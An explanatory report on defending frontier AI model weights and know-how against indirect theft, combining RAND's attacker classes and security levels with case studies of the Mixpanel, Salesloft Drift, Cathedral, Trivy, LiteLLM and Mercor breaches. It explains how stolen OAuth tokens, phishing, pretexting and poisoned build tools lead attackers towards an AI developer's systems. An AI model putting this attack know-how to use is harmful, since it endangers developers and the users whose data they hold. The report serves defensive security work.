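# Protecting frontier AI model weights from vendor compromise and social engineering

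## Model weights, their possible thieves and the five security levels

The weights of an AI model are the numbers it learns in training. A large language model has billions of them, and they contain nearly everything the training produced, so a computer that loads them can do what the model does. The companies behind the strongest models mostly keep their weights secret and sell access to the models over the internet. Developers that publish their weights don't need to protect them from theft. A thief can attack the servers that store secret weights, or start with a software supplier, a contractor or an employee deceived by a caller, and work towards the weights from there.

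### Why a copy is enough

Training a frontier model, meaning one of the most capable of its day, costs far more than running it. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organisation RAND, gives reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. It gives an estimated running cost of under half a cent per thousand tokens (a token is about three quarters of a word). These figures are old, but the gap between training and running costs makes model weights worth stealing.

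To run the model, a thief who has the weight files needs only computers and knowledge of the model's architecture, the structure into which the weights fit. RAND considers the architecture harder to protect than the weights because an engineer can remember it, and adds that a thief might be able to infer it from the weights anyway.

A developer that runs its own model can refuse requests, watch for misuse and close accounts, but it can do none of this with a stolen copy. The thief can run the copy without restrictions and train it further for purposes the developer would have blocked. The developer cannot take the copy back, and may not even notice the theft, because it still has the original. RAND counts at least one, and arguably two, of the most capable models of their time as having leaked irreversibly by 2024.

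### Where the copies sit

RAND distinguishes five environments where a model needs protection: the cluster of machines that trains it, the research systems where staff adapt and study it, the developer's own internal use, the servers that answer the public's requests, and the premises of any outside organisation that runs it independently. The public servers are particularly difficult to protect because they have to stay online, so the developer cannot keep the weights on disconnected machines.

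Some of these machines belong to other companies. OpenAI, in a statement quoted in VentureBeat's *Why Anthropic and OpenAI are obsessed with securing LLM model weights*, named Microsoft as its technology partner and said that it keeps the weights controlled by giving third parties access to its most capable models through an API. An API, or application programming interface, lets one program send requests to another. Outside evaluators have a copy of the weights to protect only if they run the model on their own machines instead of testing it through an API. Even evaluators without a copy can be useful to a thief. RAND points out that third-party auditors may have privileged access to internal networks, and an attacker who takes over an auditor's account can launch the next stage of the attack from inside.

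Every extra copy of the weights must be defended, because the weights are only as secure as their least secure copy. RAND's experts estimated a 40 to 60 percent chance that a capable criminal group could exploit an additional, less secure copy of sensitive data, and a more than 80 percent chance that a leading state could.

### The indirect route

An indirect theft has four steps. The attacker first targets an outside party, such as a software vendor or contractor, or deceives an employee who does not guard the weights. The attacker uses them to gain a foothold, which is the first account or machine the attacker controls inside the developer. A foothold is seldom enough by itself, since a recruiter's mailbox, for example, does not give access to the training cluster. The attacker therefore looks for wider access, perhaps through a password left in a shared document or an account with more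 rights. Finally, the attacker has to copy the weights out.

The early steps have a precedent in military contracting. According to the talk *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights*, Chinese attackers stole many of the plans for the American F-35 fighter by targeting less secure companies in the project and using that access to reach others.

Copying the weights out differs from the earlier steps because frontier models take up terabytes, which, in RAND's view, makes their theft easier to monitor or prevent. Copying a terabyte takes a little over two hours at a gigabit per second, but three months at a megabit per second. RAND's experts argued heatedly about whether a developer can cap the flow that tightly and still do its work. Before the copying starts, an indirect theft looks much like a break-in at any other company, so incidents from other industries are fair evidence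 about the early steps but much weaker evidence about the last.

### The basic terms

Much of the attack route involves ordinary office software. With software as a service (SaaS), a vendor runs the software on its own servers and stores its customers' data there. For example, if a developer writes its research plans in an online document editor, the plans are stored on the vendor's servers.

Programs of this kind often connect to one another with access tokens, which are digital keys that let one program act on a user's account in another without the password. OAuth is the usual standard for issuing them. When an employee allows a scheduling app to read their work calendar, the app receives a token. Anyone who steals the token can also read the calendar until the token expires or someone cancels it.

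Single sign-on lets an engineer log in once and then open email, chat, the code store and other company applications without another password. An attacker who gets that login can open them too. The usual protection is multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof besides the password, such as a code on the engineer's phone or a small hardware key plugged into the laptop. RAND warns that slightly more advanced deception defeats the most common forms of multi-factor authentication, and cites a criminal service, reportedly sold for $400 a month, that does so. Hardware keys resist such deception better, which is why security staff call them phishing-resistant.

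Social engineering means influencing people into doing something that helps an attack. Phishing does this with deceptive messages, typically ones that lead to a fake login page. Pretexting means playing an invented role to get information or access, such as posing as a lift engineer and asking the receptionist which floor the servers are on. Vishing is phishing by voice call, as when a caller claims to be from the IT desk and asks an employee for a login code. Vishing often involves pretexting, since the caller usually needs a role to play.

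### Five classes of attacker, five levels of protection

Comparing these routes with one another and with the alternatives requires some idea of who is attacking. RAND (2024) based its framework on the literature and on interviews with 32 experts, including government security personnel, industry security specialists and staff of frontier AI companies. The framework lists 38 attack vectors, or distinct ways of getting closer to the weights. RAND included a vector if it found a successful real-world case, if most of the experts who commented thought the method was new but likely, or if several of them reported non-public cases.

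The vectors fall into nine categories:

- running unauthorised code
- compromising existing credentials, such as passwords and keys
- undermining the access control system
- bypassing the main security system
- attacks specific to AI
- unusual access to data or networks, such as wiretaps
- physical access
- supply chain attacks
- human intelligence, which covers bribery, extortion and planted staff

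Social engineering belongs under credentials because it usually yields a stolen login. Vendors belong under the supply chain, which RAND defines broadly to include chips, printers and the wiring in the walls as well as chat and video-call software.

RAND sorts attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC1 to OC5) by the resources behind a single operation. Each class has a matching security level (SL1 to SL5), which includes all the measures of the levels below it.

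| Attacker class | Effort comparable to | Typical cases | Matching level | Example of how the level protects the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | One person with limited expertise, several days, up to $1,000 | Hobbyists, untargeted attacks | SL1 | Access controls and access logs |
| OC2 | One capable professional, several weeks, up to $10,000 | Individual professional hackers | SL2 | Weights only on servers, never on laptops |
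| OC3 | Ten experienced professionals, several months, up to $1 million; also insiders | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | SL3 | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying |
| OC4 | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million, state resources | State-sponsored groups, intelligence agencies | SL4 | Hardware limits on the rate of output |
| OC5 | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion, state resources | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | SL5 | Storage on a completely isolated network, except for production use |

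RAND is less confident about the protection that higher levels offer. It says a system at SL1 can "likely thwart" amateurs, but only that one could plausibly claim a system at SL5 would stop most top-priority state operations. In 2024 it judged SL5 impossible for the time being. Its experts largely agreed on what SL1 and SL2 should contain but disagreed widely about SL4 and SL5. Some thought the SL3 measures were sufficient against every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder the strongest states.

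Insiders matter for indirect theft because an outsider who has taken over a researcher's account is in much the same position as the researcher. RAND therefore expects the SL3 measures against insiders to work against people who masquerade as insiders too. A disgruntled researcher has far less money and hacking skill than a crime syndicate but already has access, and RAND puts both in OC3 because defending against either takes a comparable investment. SL2 does not cover insiders at all, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks for a system at that level.

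### What the experts thought would succeed

RAND published a score from 1 to 5 for each pairing of attack vector and attacker class, and each score stands for a range of probabilities. These are the ranges for the vectors closest to the indirect route.

| Vector | OC1 | OC2 | OC3 | OC4 | OC5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social engineering | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Using exposed credentials | 40–60% | 40–60% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
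| Expanding illegitimate access | 20–40% | 40–60% | over 80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Services and equipment the organisation uses | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Outside code in the organisation's software | up to 20% | 20–40% | 60–80% | over 80% | over 80% |
| Vendors with access to information | up to 20% | up to 20% | 20–40% | 40–60% | 60–80% |
| Bribes and cooperation | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
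| Extortion | up to 20% | up to 20% | 60–80% | 60–80% | over 80% |
| Placing a candidate in a job | up to 20% | up to 20% | up to 20% | 40–60% | over 80% |

Only two of the 38 vectors, social engineering and the expansion of illegitimate access, reach the top range for criminal groups and insiders. On the indirect route, an attacker uses the first and then the second. The experts thus thought that a competent criminal group would probably get in by deceiving someone and would probably then expand its access.

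These numbers are expert judgements, not measurements. RAND describes each score as a rough "center of mass" of opinion. Most experts commented on only a minority of the vectors. Their views varied much more on supply chains and human intelligence than on digital attacks, so the lower rows are less reliable than the upper ones.

An attack counts as a success in these estimates if it directly helps the attacker towards the weights, even if several obstacles remain. The chance of losing the model through social engineering is therefore well below the "over 80%" given for it. The experts assumed the victim was an average technology company with SL1 protection, and a well-defended AI developer ought to do better. But they gave social engineering those odds even though SL1 already includes single sign-on and multi-factor authentication.

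Other features of the method tend to make the estimates too low. Each estimate covers a single operation, but attackers can try again. If each attempt had a 30 percent chance of success and the attempts were independent, the chance of at least one success in five attempts would be about 83 percent. The scores also date from 2024, and RAND marked social engineering as a vector that could change very rapidly.

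RAND generally places defences against an attack vector in the lowest security level whose matching attackers score above 1, meaning a chance of more than about 20 percent. By this rule, a developer should start defending against social engineering at SL1, against compromised services and equipment at SL2, against bribery and vendors with access to information at SL3, and against planted job candidates at SL4.

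RAND scores vendors with access to information well below vendors whose products the developer uses, for every class of attacker above the amateurs. It doesn't explain individual scores, but a likely reason is that success means stealing the weights, and a vendor that only holds a customer's information can lose all of it without bringing the thief any closer to them. The loss can still do harm, because a rival might want other things besides the weights.

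### Weights and know-how

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's framework to the other main target for thieves, algorithmic insights, which are the techniques and design know-how behind better models. Examples include a new architecture, a better way of cleaning training data, and a trick that makes a finished model run faster. These insights are valuable. About every eight months between 2012 and 2023, better algorithms halved the computing power that language models needed to reach a given level of performance.

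The weights are files, so a developer can count the copies, move them to a few guarded servers and forbid all others. Know-how is harder to control because it is scattered across code, design documents, chat messages, slides and the memories of everyone who worked on it. It can also be very small, and experts at the workshop behind the study said that some of the most transformative ideas could leak through an overheard phone call or a conversation at a party. A cap on outgoing data might delay the theft of a terabyte by months, but it would not stop an idea that fits in a paragraph from leaking.

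Stolen weights give the thief a working model at once, but only that model. A stolen insight is useless until someone with enough computing power, data and engineering talent applies it, but it can then improve every model they train. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues give the example of training a model on human ratings of its answers. A rival that stole this technique before it was published would have had no model to run, but could have made each of its later models more useful. The two kinds of theft overlap a little, since access to the weights can reveal some of the methods that produced them.

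The 2026 study lists 44 vectors, 38 of them from the earlier framework. The six new ones include drawing information out of people in conversation, reading over someone's shoulder and the risk from former employees. The study's experts rated several vectors as feasible even for amateurs, including social engineering, exposed credentials and compromises of the software supply chain. In 2024 the experts had given amateurs at most a 20 percent chance of attacking through outside code. The shift may reflect a growing threat, but the two results are not directly comparable. The later study drew on 20 experts, converted their yes-or-no ratings of each vector to a five-point scale, and asked about the theft of insights, which are easier to reach than weights. An attacker who gets into a single researcher's laptop may find valuable insights there, but a developer that meets SL2 keeps its weights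 elsewhere.

The same difference determines what a breach at a vendor can expose. A thief who breaks into a company that hosts a developer's chats and documents can get know-how immediately. The thief may also find passwords or access tokens that help in an attempt on the weights, but would still need to gain wider access and copy them. A cloud provider whose machines run the model has the weights themselves. A developer's security level for its weights is therefore a poor guide to the security of its chats and documents. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues use separate scales for weights and insights, and consider it reasonable for a developer to aim for level 4 on its weights and stay at level 2 on its insights if it thinks the weights are the likelier target.

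## How a breach at a software vendor reaches its customers

An attacker who breaks into a software vendor can copy the data the vendor stores for its customers. If the vendor's software connects to its customers' other programs, the attacker can also steal the access tokens for those connections and use them to enter the customers' accounts in those programs.

### Copying the vendor's own store

For example, a developer that uses a web analytics vendor adds a few lines of the vendor's code to its website. The code sends a record of each page visit to the vendor's servers, and the developer's staff can view charts of who visited and what they did. An attacker who takes over a vendor employee's account or finds a flaw in the vendor's software may be able to export those records.

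The theft happens on machines that the customer neither runs nor monitors. Nothing unusual appears in the customer's own logs, so the customer usually depends on the vendor to report the theft and what was taken. The direct damage is limited to the data the customer had sent to the vendor, but it can spread if that data includes passwords or keys that work elsewhere.

### Stealing the tokens

Token theft goes further because the vendor holds the means of entering other systems. Suppose a company wants a sales chatbot to save its conversations in Salesforce, a widely used program for customer records. With OAuth, the connection and its theft work like this:

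1. An administrator at the company asks to connect the chatbot to Salesforce.
2. Salesforce asks the administrator to log in, with a password and a second proof, and to approve the rights that the chatbot wants.
3. Salesforce gives the chatbot's vendor an access token, which often expires within hours, and usually a refresh token, which the vendor can exchange for new access tokens over a much longer period.
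4. The vendor stores these tokens on its servers, next to those of its other customers. Its software presents a token each time it reads or writes a record.
5. An attacker breaks into the vendor's servers, copies the tokens and presents them to Salesforce in the same way.

Multi-factor authentication protects only the login in the second step. Salesforce issues the token after that login and doesn't require the second proof again when a program presents the token. Most tokens are "bearer" tokens, so the service accepts them from whoever holds them. Similarly, a hotel receptionist may check a guest's passport before handing over a key card, but anyone who steals the card can open the room.

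A phishing-resistant hardware key does not stop an attacker from using a token they have already stolen. Changing the administrator's password may not help either, because many services leave existing tokens valid when a password changes. Someone has to revoke the token itself. Some services can also restrict where a token works, for instance to the vendor's own network addresses.

A stolen token grants only the rights that the administrator approved, so a calendar token doesn't give access to the code store. But misuse within those rights is hard to notice, because it causes no failed logins or new-device alerts, and a connected program may read thousands of records on a normal day. The remaining signs are an unfamiliar network address or an unusually large export.

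An attacker can also get a token without breaching a vendor, by phoning an employee and persuading them to approve a malicious application. A breached vendor is more useful to the attacker because its servers may hold tokens for hundreds of companies whose staff made no mistake.

### Mixpanel, November 2025

OpenAI used Mixpanel, an analytics company, on platform.openai.com, where programmers manage their API access to its models. The attack began with phishing by text message ("smishing"), which Mixpanel detected on 8 November 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *OpenAI User Data Exposed in Mixpanel Hack*. Mixpanel gave no technical details of the intrusion, but its response suggests that the attackers used the messages to obtain staff logins. It reset employee passwords, replaced compromised credentials, ended active sessions and blocked the attackers' network addresses. Outside experts helped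 with the forensic analysis, according to CyberInsider.

OpenAI's *What to know about a recent Mixpanel security incident* (2025) dates the discovery of the data theft to 9 November, when Mixpanel became aware that an attacker had entered part of its systems and exported a dataset. For each affected account, the dataset could include:

- the user's name and email address
- the user's approximate location (city, state and country)
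- the browser and operating system
- the websites that had referred the user
- user or organisation ID numbers

The attacker did not get chats, API requests, passwords, payment details or API keys. OpenAI also confirmed that the breach did not affect session tokens or authentication tokens for its services, and it found no evidence of any effect outside Mixpanel's systems. It therefore did not advise users to change their passwords or keys.

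Mixpanel gave OpenAI the affected dataset on 25 November, 16 days after learning of the theft, and OpenAI published its notice the next day. Mixpanel had already told OpenAI that it was investigating, but OpenAI does not say when. Until the dataset arrived, OpenAI could at best have issued a general warning, because it didn't know whose details the attacker had or what those details were. A vendor needs time to work out what an attacker took, but the attacker could have started writing to the people in the dataset on the first day.

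OpenAI's original notice also left some people out. It described the affected people as API users, and both SecurityWeek and CyberInsider reported that the breach had not affected ChatGPT users. On 19 December OpenAI corrected this, saying that the data also covered a limited number of ChatGPT users who had submitted help-centre tickets or logged in to the API site. OpenAI says it had notified these people at the same time as everyone else.

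OpenAI removed Mixpanel from its production services and then stopped using the company. It also began wider security reviews of its vendors and raised its requirements for them. Dropping a vendor prevents it from receiving new records, but the attacker still has the stolen copy. Sending Mixpanel less data would have protected users more. Analytics software can usually count visits by an ID number alone, and a stolen list of ID numbers without names or email addresses would have been of little use for phishing.

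This breach did not bring the attacker closer to OpenAI's weights. The records mostly described OpenAI's customers rather than its staff, so the most likely misuse was impersonating OpenAI in messages to customers. The attacker could also have posed as a customer to OpenAI's support staff.

### Salesloft Drift, August 2025

The theft of tokens from Drift three months earlier affected far more companies. Drift, owned by the American sales software company Salesloft, was a chatbot that businesses put on their websites to talk to potential buyers. It connected to those businesses' other software, especially Salesforce, to pass on what visitors told it.

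Salesloft hired Mandiant, a security firm owned by Google, to investigate. Salesloft said the attackers had access to its GitHub account from March to June 2025, and that they downloaded code and added a guest user. They then got into Drift's Amazon cloud environment and took the OAuth tokens that connected Drift to its customers' programs. Salesloft did not explain how the attackers first got into the GitHub account.

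Google's Threat Intelligence Group reported on 26 August that the attackers used the tokens to export large amounts of data from companies' Salesforce accounts between 8 August and at least 18 August. They then searched the data for passwords, keys to Amazon's cloud and access tokens for Snowflake, a service for storing and analysing data. Google concluded that their main aim was to collect such credentials, which could let them into other systems just as the tokens from Drift had let them into Salesforce.

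Salesforce and Salesloft revoked all of Drift's Salesforce tokens on 20 August, 12 days after the exports began. On 28 August Google announced that the attackers had also taken tokens for Drift's email connection and had used them on 9 August to read mail in a very small number of Google Workspace accounts. Google now advised Drift's customers to treat every token stored in Drift or connected to it as compromised. Salesloft took Drift offline in early September.

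The attackers had deleted the records of their export jobs, but the underlying logs survived, and Google told companies to search them for signs of theft. This helped customers work out afterwards what they had lost, but it would have been little help in stopping the exports unless someone was already watching the logs.

Google counted more than 700 organisations as potentially affected, though confirmed thefts may be fewer. Those that confirmed a loss included the security companies Cloudflare, Palo Alto Networks and Zscaler, so a capable security team did not reliably protect a company when its vendor lost tokens. The data stolen from Cloudflare included the text of support cases, where customers sometimes paste logs, passwords or keys. Cloudflare searched that text, found 104 of its own API tokens and replaced them all, and it saw no suspicious activity connected with them.

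An AI developer with the same set-up would face the same danger. A token for a sales program doesn't give access to a training cluster, but a cloud key that an engineer pasted into a support ticket might give access to a machine much closer to the cluster. How far the attacker gets depends on the key's permissions and on whether the developer has separated the network that holds the weights from the rest of the company.

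### Cathedral, October 2026

Cathedral's test of Anthropic, a frontier developer, involved Anthropic's internal data. Cathedral is an American start-up that wants to use AI for offensive and defensive US military cyber operations. It launched with $160 million in funding at a $1.4 billion valuation, according to the OECD's *AI Military Cyber Startup Cathedral Launched with $1.4 Billion Valuation* (2026). Its four founders had worked at the Department of Government Efficiency, the cost-cutting office that Elon Musk had led.

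On 26 October 2026 Cathedral announced that its AI agents, programs that pursue a goal over many steps with little human direction, had found ways into Anthropic's business systems in less than 12 hours. Chowdhary (2026), in *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours*, reports that they got in through third-party software for administration, sales, HR and IT. Cathedral's draft report lists employees' pay, job offers, meeting transcripts, internal communications and Slack messages about Anthropic's advanced models among the data they reached. (Slack is a program for workplace chat.)

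The public accounts name neither the vendors nor the flaws, so it is unclear whether the agents read data stored by the vendors, used tokens to move between programs, or did something else.

According to *Elon Musk-Linked Startup Says Its AI Agents Hacked Anthropic in Just Hours* (Tangermann, 2026), Anthropic told The Washington Post that Cathedral had spent days trying to break into Anthropic's own software, then gave up and turned to business software that Anthropic used. This is consistent with Cathedral's figure of 12 hours if that figure covers only the attempt that worked. The failed attempt is a good sign for Anthropic's own software, but it also suggests that the vendors' software was easier to break into.

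#### How serious it was

Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had reached a "limited set" of sales, HR and IT systems. It said that Cathedral never reached customers' conversations, Claude's responses, source code or model weights, and that Cathedral had overstated the implications for national security. Cathedral's own list, as Chowdhary reports it, doesn't include weights or source code either. The companies therefore disagree mainly about how much the things Cathedral did reach matter.

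Pay data and job offers do not help anyone run a model, but messages and meeting transcripts about advanced models might contain algorithmic insights, which Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consider a separate target for thieves. The value of these records depends on what staff wrote, which is not public.

Capable states hardly needed a start-up to show them this method. RAND's experts already thought in 2024 that it would probably work for crime syndicates as well as for leading states. An unnamed official in the Trump administration told the Post that if "a bunch of kids" with a new company could do this, the Chinese might not be far behind. That underrates both China and Cathedral, which has $160 million and contracts with at least three federal agencies. RAND had assumed that a syndicate would put a team to work for several months, but Cathedral used AI agents and was faster. If agents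 can search a developer's vendors for flaws in half a day, less capable attackers can try this route, and any attacker can try it more often.

One exercise is weak evidence for such a large change, particularly when it comes from a company that sells AI for hacking and benefits from a dramatic result. Anthropic has the opposite incentive. Cathedral's report was still a draft when it became news, and no independent party had settled the dispute.

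#### Who noticed, and when

Anthropic said that its monitoring "flagged some of Cathedral's activity before they reported it to us" and that it shut off Cathedral's access the same day. By that account, it did better than Drift's customers, who lost data for more than a week. But "some" implies that the monitoring didn't flag the rest before that report. It is also unclear from the statement how long the agents had been inside when the alert came and how much they had read by then. The timing matters because an alert can help limit further damage but can't reverse the copying of transcripts that an agent has already taken.

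Anthropic also said it had no evidence that anyone besides Cathedral had exploited the flaws. This is some evidence that no one else did, because a search through old logs can find what live alerts missed. But such a search is limited by how complete the logs were, and when software runs on a vendor's servers, the vendor largely decides what to record.

#### Whether Cathedral kept to the rules

Cathedral ran the test under Anthropic's vulnerability disclosure programme, which lets outside researchers look for flaws in the company's systems and report them. Anthropic says that Cathedral did not disclose all of its testing. Cathedral says that it limited its data access to the absolute minimum, in line with best practice in security research.

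Cathedral's answer doesn't address Anthropic's complaint about incomplete reporting. Cathedral defends how little data it looked at, but a tester could read very little and still fail to report everything it tried. The company needs complete reporting so that its security staff can tell the tester's traces from those of a real intruder who may have used the same flaw.

A developer can invite researchers to attack its own systems, but it normally can't give consent for a vendor whose servers also hold other customers' data. Chowdhary does not report whether the vendors had agreed to the test. Developers who want outsiders to test attacks through vendors regularly will probably have to write permission for it into their vendor contracts.

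### What each breach exposed

| | Mixpanel | Salesloft Drift | Cathedral |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entry point | Text-message phishing | Salesloft's GitHub account, then tokens in Drift's cloud environment | Flaws in unnamed business software |
| Whose data | OpenAI's API users and some ChatGPT users, plus other Mixpanel customers | More than 700 organisations, potentially | Anthropic |
| Personal details | Names, email addresses, rough locations, account IDs | Customers' contact details | Pay and job offers |
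| Internal text | None reported | Support cases, and email in a few accounts | Meeting transcripts, Slack messages |
| Passwords, keys or tokens | None belonging to OpenAI or its users | OAuth tokens, plus passwords and keys found in the text | None reported |
| Time from discovery or first use to response | 16 days from discovery to delivery of OpenAI's data | 12 days from first exports to revocation of the Salesforce tokens | Access shut off on the day of detection, according to Anthropic |

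None of these companies held a copy of a frontier model for its customers. Contractors that work on the models themselves, such as the training-data supplier Mercor, can hold more sensitive material.

### How stolen records help an impersonator

Someone who wants to deceive an employee by phone or message has to know whom to contact, whom to impersonate and what to talk about. Much of this is public for a well-known company because staff list their jobs on networking sites, and stolen internal records supply the rest.

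Attackers can use stolen names and email addresses to choose phishing targets, and account details to make their messages more convincing. An email that quotes a customer's real OpenAI organisation ID looks more like a genuine notice than one that opens with "Dear user". OpenAI gave this reason when it warned users to expect credible-looking phishing after the Mixpanel breach. It told them to check that messages came from an official OpenAI domain, and reminded them that it never asks for passwords, API keys or verification codes by email, text or chat. In that warning, OpenAI did not report any phishing that had used the data.

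An attacker can use job roles to choose targets, and might target an administrator who can reset logins or an assistant who arranges access for a research team. Job offers identify people who are about to start work. New employees don't yet know their colleagues' voices or the IT desk's habits, and they expect calls about setting up accounts. Pay records could help with RAND's other human routes, since a recruiter or briber could use them to work out what offer might tempt a particular engineer.

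Internal messages give an attacker something specific to call about. If a transcript shows that a team had trouble with its remote login on Tuesday, a caller on Wednesday can claim to be following up. The caller can use the project's internal name, mention the manager who complained and copy the way colleagues write. An employee who would hang up on a vague request for a login code has less reason to doubt someone who already knows about the problem.

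Stolen HR records can also help an attacker pass a company's checks on callers. Some help desks confirm identity by asking for facts such as an employee number, a start date or a manager's name, and an attacker with the records may be able to answer all of these correctly. A company can replace a stolen password or revoke a token the same day, but it can't change an employee's start date, so the help desk has to stop accepting it as proof of identity.

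## Data suppliers, outside evaluators and other contractors

AI developers hire outside firms and individuals to write and rate training data, test unreleased models and answer customers' questions. Unlike software vendors, which mostly handle data their customers send them, these contractors often need a login to the developer's labelling platform, an early version of a model, or instructions that explain what the next model should learn. An attacker who takes over a contractor's account gains the access the developer deliberately gave that contractor, and is hard to detect while their activity resembles the contractor's ordinary work.

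The developer also has less control over contractors than over its own staff. It can configure and monitor the laptops it gives to employees, but contractors' workers often use their own machines and accounts. The developer's security team can't see whether those machines have password-stealing software on them. The developer may not know who is using an account, because it relies on the contractor to report who has joined and left.

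One supplier may also serve several competitors. Mercor, an American start-up founded in 2023, recruits doctors, lawyers, engineers and other experts to produce training data. Its clients have included Meta, OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, according to The Next Web's *Meta freezes AI data work after breach puts training secrets at risk* (2026). A thief who broke into Mercor could therefore learn some of how all four companies train their models without breaking into each one.

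### Trivy, March 2026

The attack that reached Mercor began with Trivy, a free tool maintained by Aqua Security that scans software for known weaknesses. Mercor may never have used Trivy itself. Many programming teams run it automatically each time they build a new version of their product. The machine that runs it often also holds the passwords and keys for publishing that version, which anyone who controls Trivy can then read.

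According to Aqua Security's *Ongoing Investigation and Continued Remediation* (2026), attackers exploited a configuration error in Trivy's automated build system in late February and took a privileged access token. The Trivy team disclosed this on 1 March and replaced its credentials, but it missed some, which the attackers used on 19 March to publish a malicious version of Trivy.

They also tampered with an add-on that runs Trivy inside GitHub's build system. Users choose a version by its label, and the attackers changed 76 of the 77 labels to point to malicious code. A team would get that code the next time it built its software, even if it had not changed its own set-up. The code collected passwords, cloud keys and tokens, then ran the real scan, so the team saw the results it expected.

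According to Aqua's timeline, the Trivy team identified and contained the attack in about three hours. But in its list of exposure times, Aqua tells anyone who used the add-on during a period of nearly twelve hours to assume that their secrets are compromised. On 22 March the attackers returned, published more malicious copies of Trivy and made some of Aqua's internal code repositories public.

Aqua found no sign that the attack had affected its paid products. It builds them on separate systems and adds changes from the free version only after a delay and a security review.

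The malware carried the name of TeamPCP, a group known for breaking into badly configured cloud systems. Aqua warns that the name could be a false flag but considers the group's involvement plausible, because the code and methods overlap with its earlier work.

### LiteLLM, March 2026

LiteLLM is a free library that lets a program send requests to many companies' AI models in the same format. Its developers used Trivy to check their own code for security problems. *Security Townhall Updates* (Dholakia and Jaff, 2026), by LiteLLM's chief executive and chief technology officer, explains how this check exposed the company to attack. Trivy ran in the same environment as every other step of the build, and the long-lived credentials for publishing LiteLLM were stored there. The build also did not specify which version of Trivy to use, and when it fetched a compromised one, the attackers could read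 those credentials.

The attackers uploaded two malicious versions of LiteLLM to the Python Package Index (PyPI), the public repository where programmers download Python libraries. They did not need to alter LiteLLM's source code to do this. Like the altered Trivy, the malicious versions searched the machine they were installed on for credentials and sent them to the attackers.

LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says the malicious versions went live on 24 March at 10:39 UTC. This date should be correct, since LiteLLM's makers investigated the release with PyPI. The Next Web gives 27 March, as does a lawsuit against Mercor that it describes. The later date may come from Telnyx, a telephone-software package that, according to Datadog Security Labs, the same campaign compromised on 27 March.

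LiteLLM says the malicious versions were available for about 40 minutes before PyPI quarantined them. PyPI's *Incident Report* (2026) gives 2 hours and 32 minutes, and more than 119,000 downloads. PyPI's figure is more convincing, partly because PyPI carried out the quarantine. At the normal rate PyPI estimates, about 1,700 installs a minute, people would install all versions of LiteLLM together about 68,000 times in 40 minutes, far fewer than the downloads PyPI counted for the malicious versions alone.

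Over the longer period they would install it nearly 260,000 times. PyPI infers that 40 to 50 percent of installations take the newest version. The rest used a fixed version, a practice called pinning, and so avoided the malware. LiteLLM's official ready-made package for running the program on a server also used pinned versions, and its users were safe.

The "cooldown" setting that PyPI recommends would also have kept out the malicious versions of LiteLLM. It makes the installer ignore any version younger than, say, three days, and PyPI removed the malicious versions within hours. But a cooldown also delays security fixes unless the team makes an exception for them.

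Pinning the Trivy add-on by label would not have protected its users, because the attackers moved the labels. Aqua now tells users to identify the code by its hash, a number computed from the code. If an attacker changes the code, the hash no longer matches.

### Mercor, March 2026

Mercor used LiteLLM. Mercor's *Notice of Data Breach* (2026), sent to affected experts on 25 June, says the malware let an intruder into some of the company's systems between 24 and 30 March, and that the intruder downloaded data. The malware collected credentials, which the intruder presumably used during those days. Mercor says it "quickly detected and blocked the activity", but by the dates it gives, the intruder had access for up to six days.

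Mercor first publicly confirmed the breach around the start of April, according to The Record's *Mercor confirms security incident tied to LiteLLM supply chain attack*. By then Lapsus$, an extortion gang known for tricking employees out of their logins, had already claimed to have Mercor's data. Nolan (2026) reported in *Mercor, a $10 billion AI startup that works with companies including OpenAI* that it was unclear how the gang got the data. Researchers at the security firm Wiz thought that TeamPCP had recently started working with Lapsus$ and similar groups. Working together would make sense, since TeamPCP had collected more credentials than one group could easily exploit.

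Mercor published fuller findings in a June update on the incident. The findings cover much less than Lapsus$ and the people suing Mercor have alleged.

| | What Mercor has confirmed | What Lapsus$ or court filings claim |
|---|---|---|
| Total amount | No figure | Up to 4 terabytes |
| Experts' personal data | Sensitive information about a "very limited subset" of nearly five million experts | A 211-gigabyte user database, about 3 terabytes of interview videos and identity documents, and more than 40,000 people affected |
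| Customers' information | A "very limited" impact, with details given to each customer privately | No separate figure |
| Source code | Not mentioned | 939 gigabytes |
| Internal messages | Not mentioned | Samples that appear to include Slack data and support tickets |
| Employees' data | None affected | No separate figure |

The Next Web says Mercor itself found that the breach had exposed about 4 terabytes. Neither of Mercor's June documents contains that figure. The samples Lapsus$ published suggest it had some real data, but a gang can publish a few genuine files and exaggerate how much else it took, since a victim will pay more to suppress a larger theft.

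Mercor has the opposite incentive, and its phrase "very limited subset" is vague. One percent of five million experts is 50,000 people, so the phrase is compatible with the lawsuit's figure of more than 40,000.

The amount matters for model weights too, because frontier models also take up terabytes. Copying 4 terabytes over six days would take an average of about 62 megabits per second, less than many home internet connections provide. Mercor stores a great deal of video, so such a flow might not have stood out. If Lapsus$ is right about the amount, the theft suggests that companies can't count on noticing a terabyte-sized copy unless they have measured their normal flow and set a limit.

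#### What the labs stood to lose

No public account of the breach suggests that Mercor held any lab's weights. The company had little need for them, since an expert can write questions or rate a model's answers without a copy of the model.

The Next Web, citing Wired, reports that the breach may have exposed labs' training methods, including how they select data, how they tell workers to label it and what training strategies they follow. These are algorithmic insights, and labelling instructions are especially compact. Twenty pages of instructions for judging answers to medical questions might show a rival what the lab considers a good answer and which mistakes it is trying to correct.

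Mercor says the breach had little effect on customers because many of them have the experts work on the customer's own platform. This reduces what a thief can find at Mercor, but it also gives many outside workers logins to the labs' systems, so an attacker who steals one may get into a lab's platform directly. Public accounts of the breach do not report that anyone did this.

#### How customers responded

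Meta paused its work with Mercor indefinitely. The Next Web reported this on 4 April, and TechRepublic's *Meta Pauses Work With Mercor After LiteLLM-Linked Data Breach* (2026) reported it two days later, but both relied on Wired, so they count as one source. OpenAI said it was investigating and did not pause its projects.

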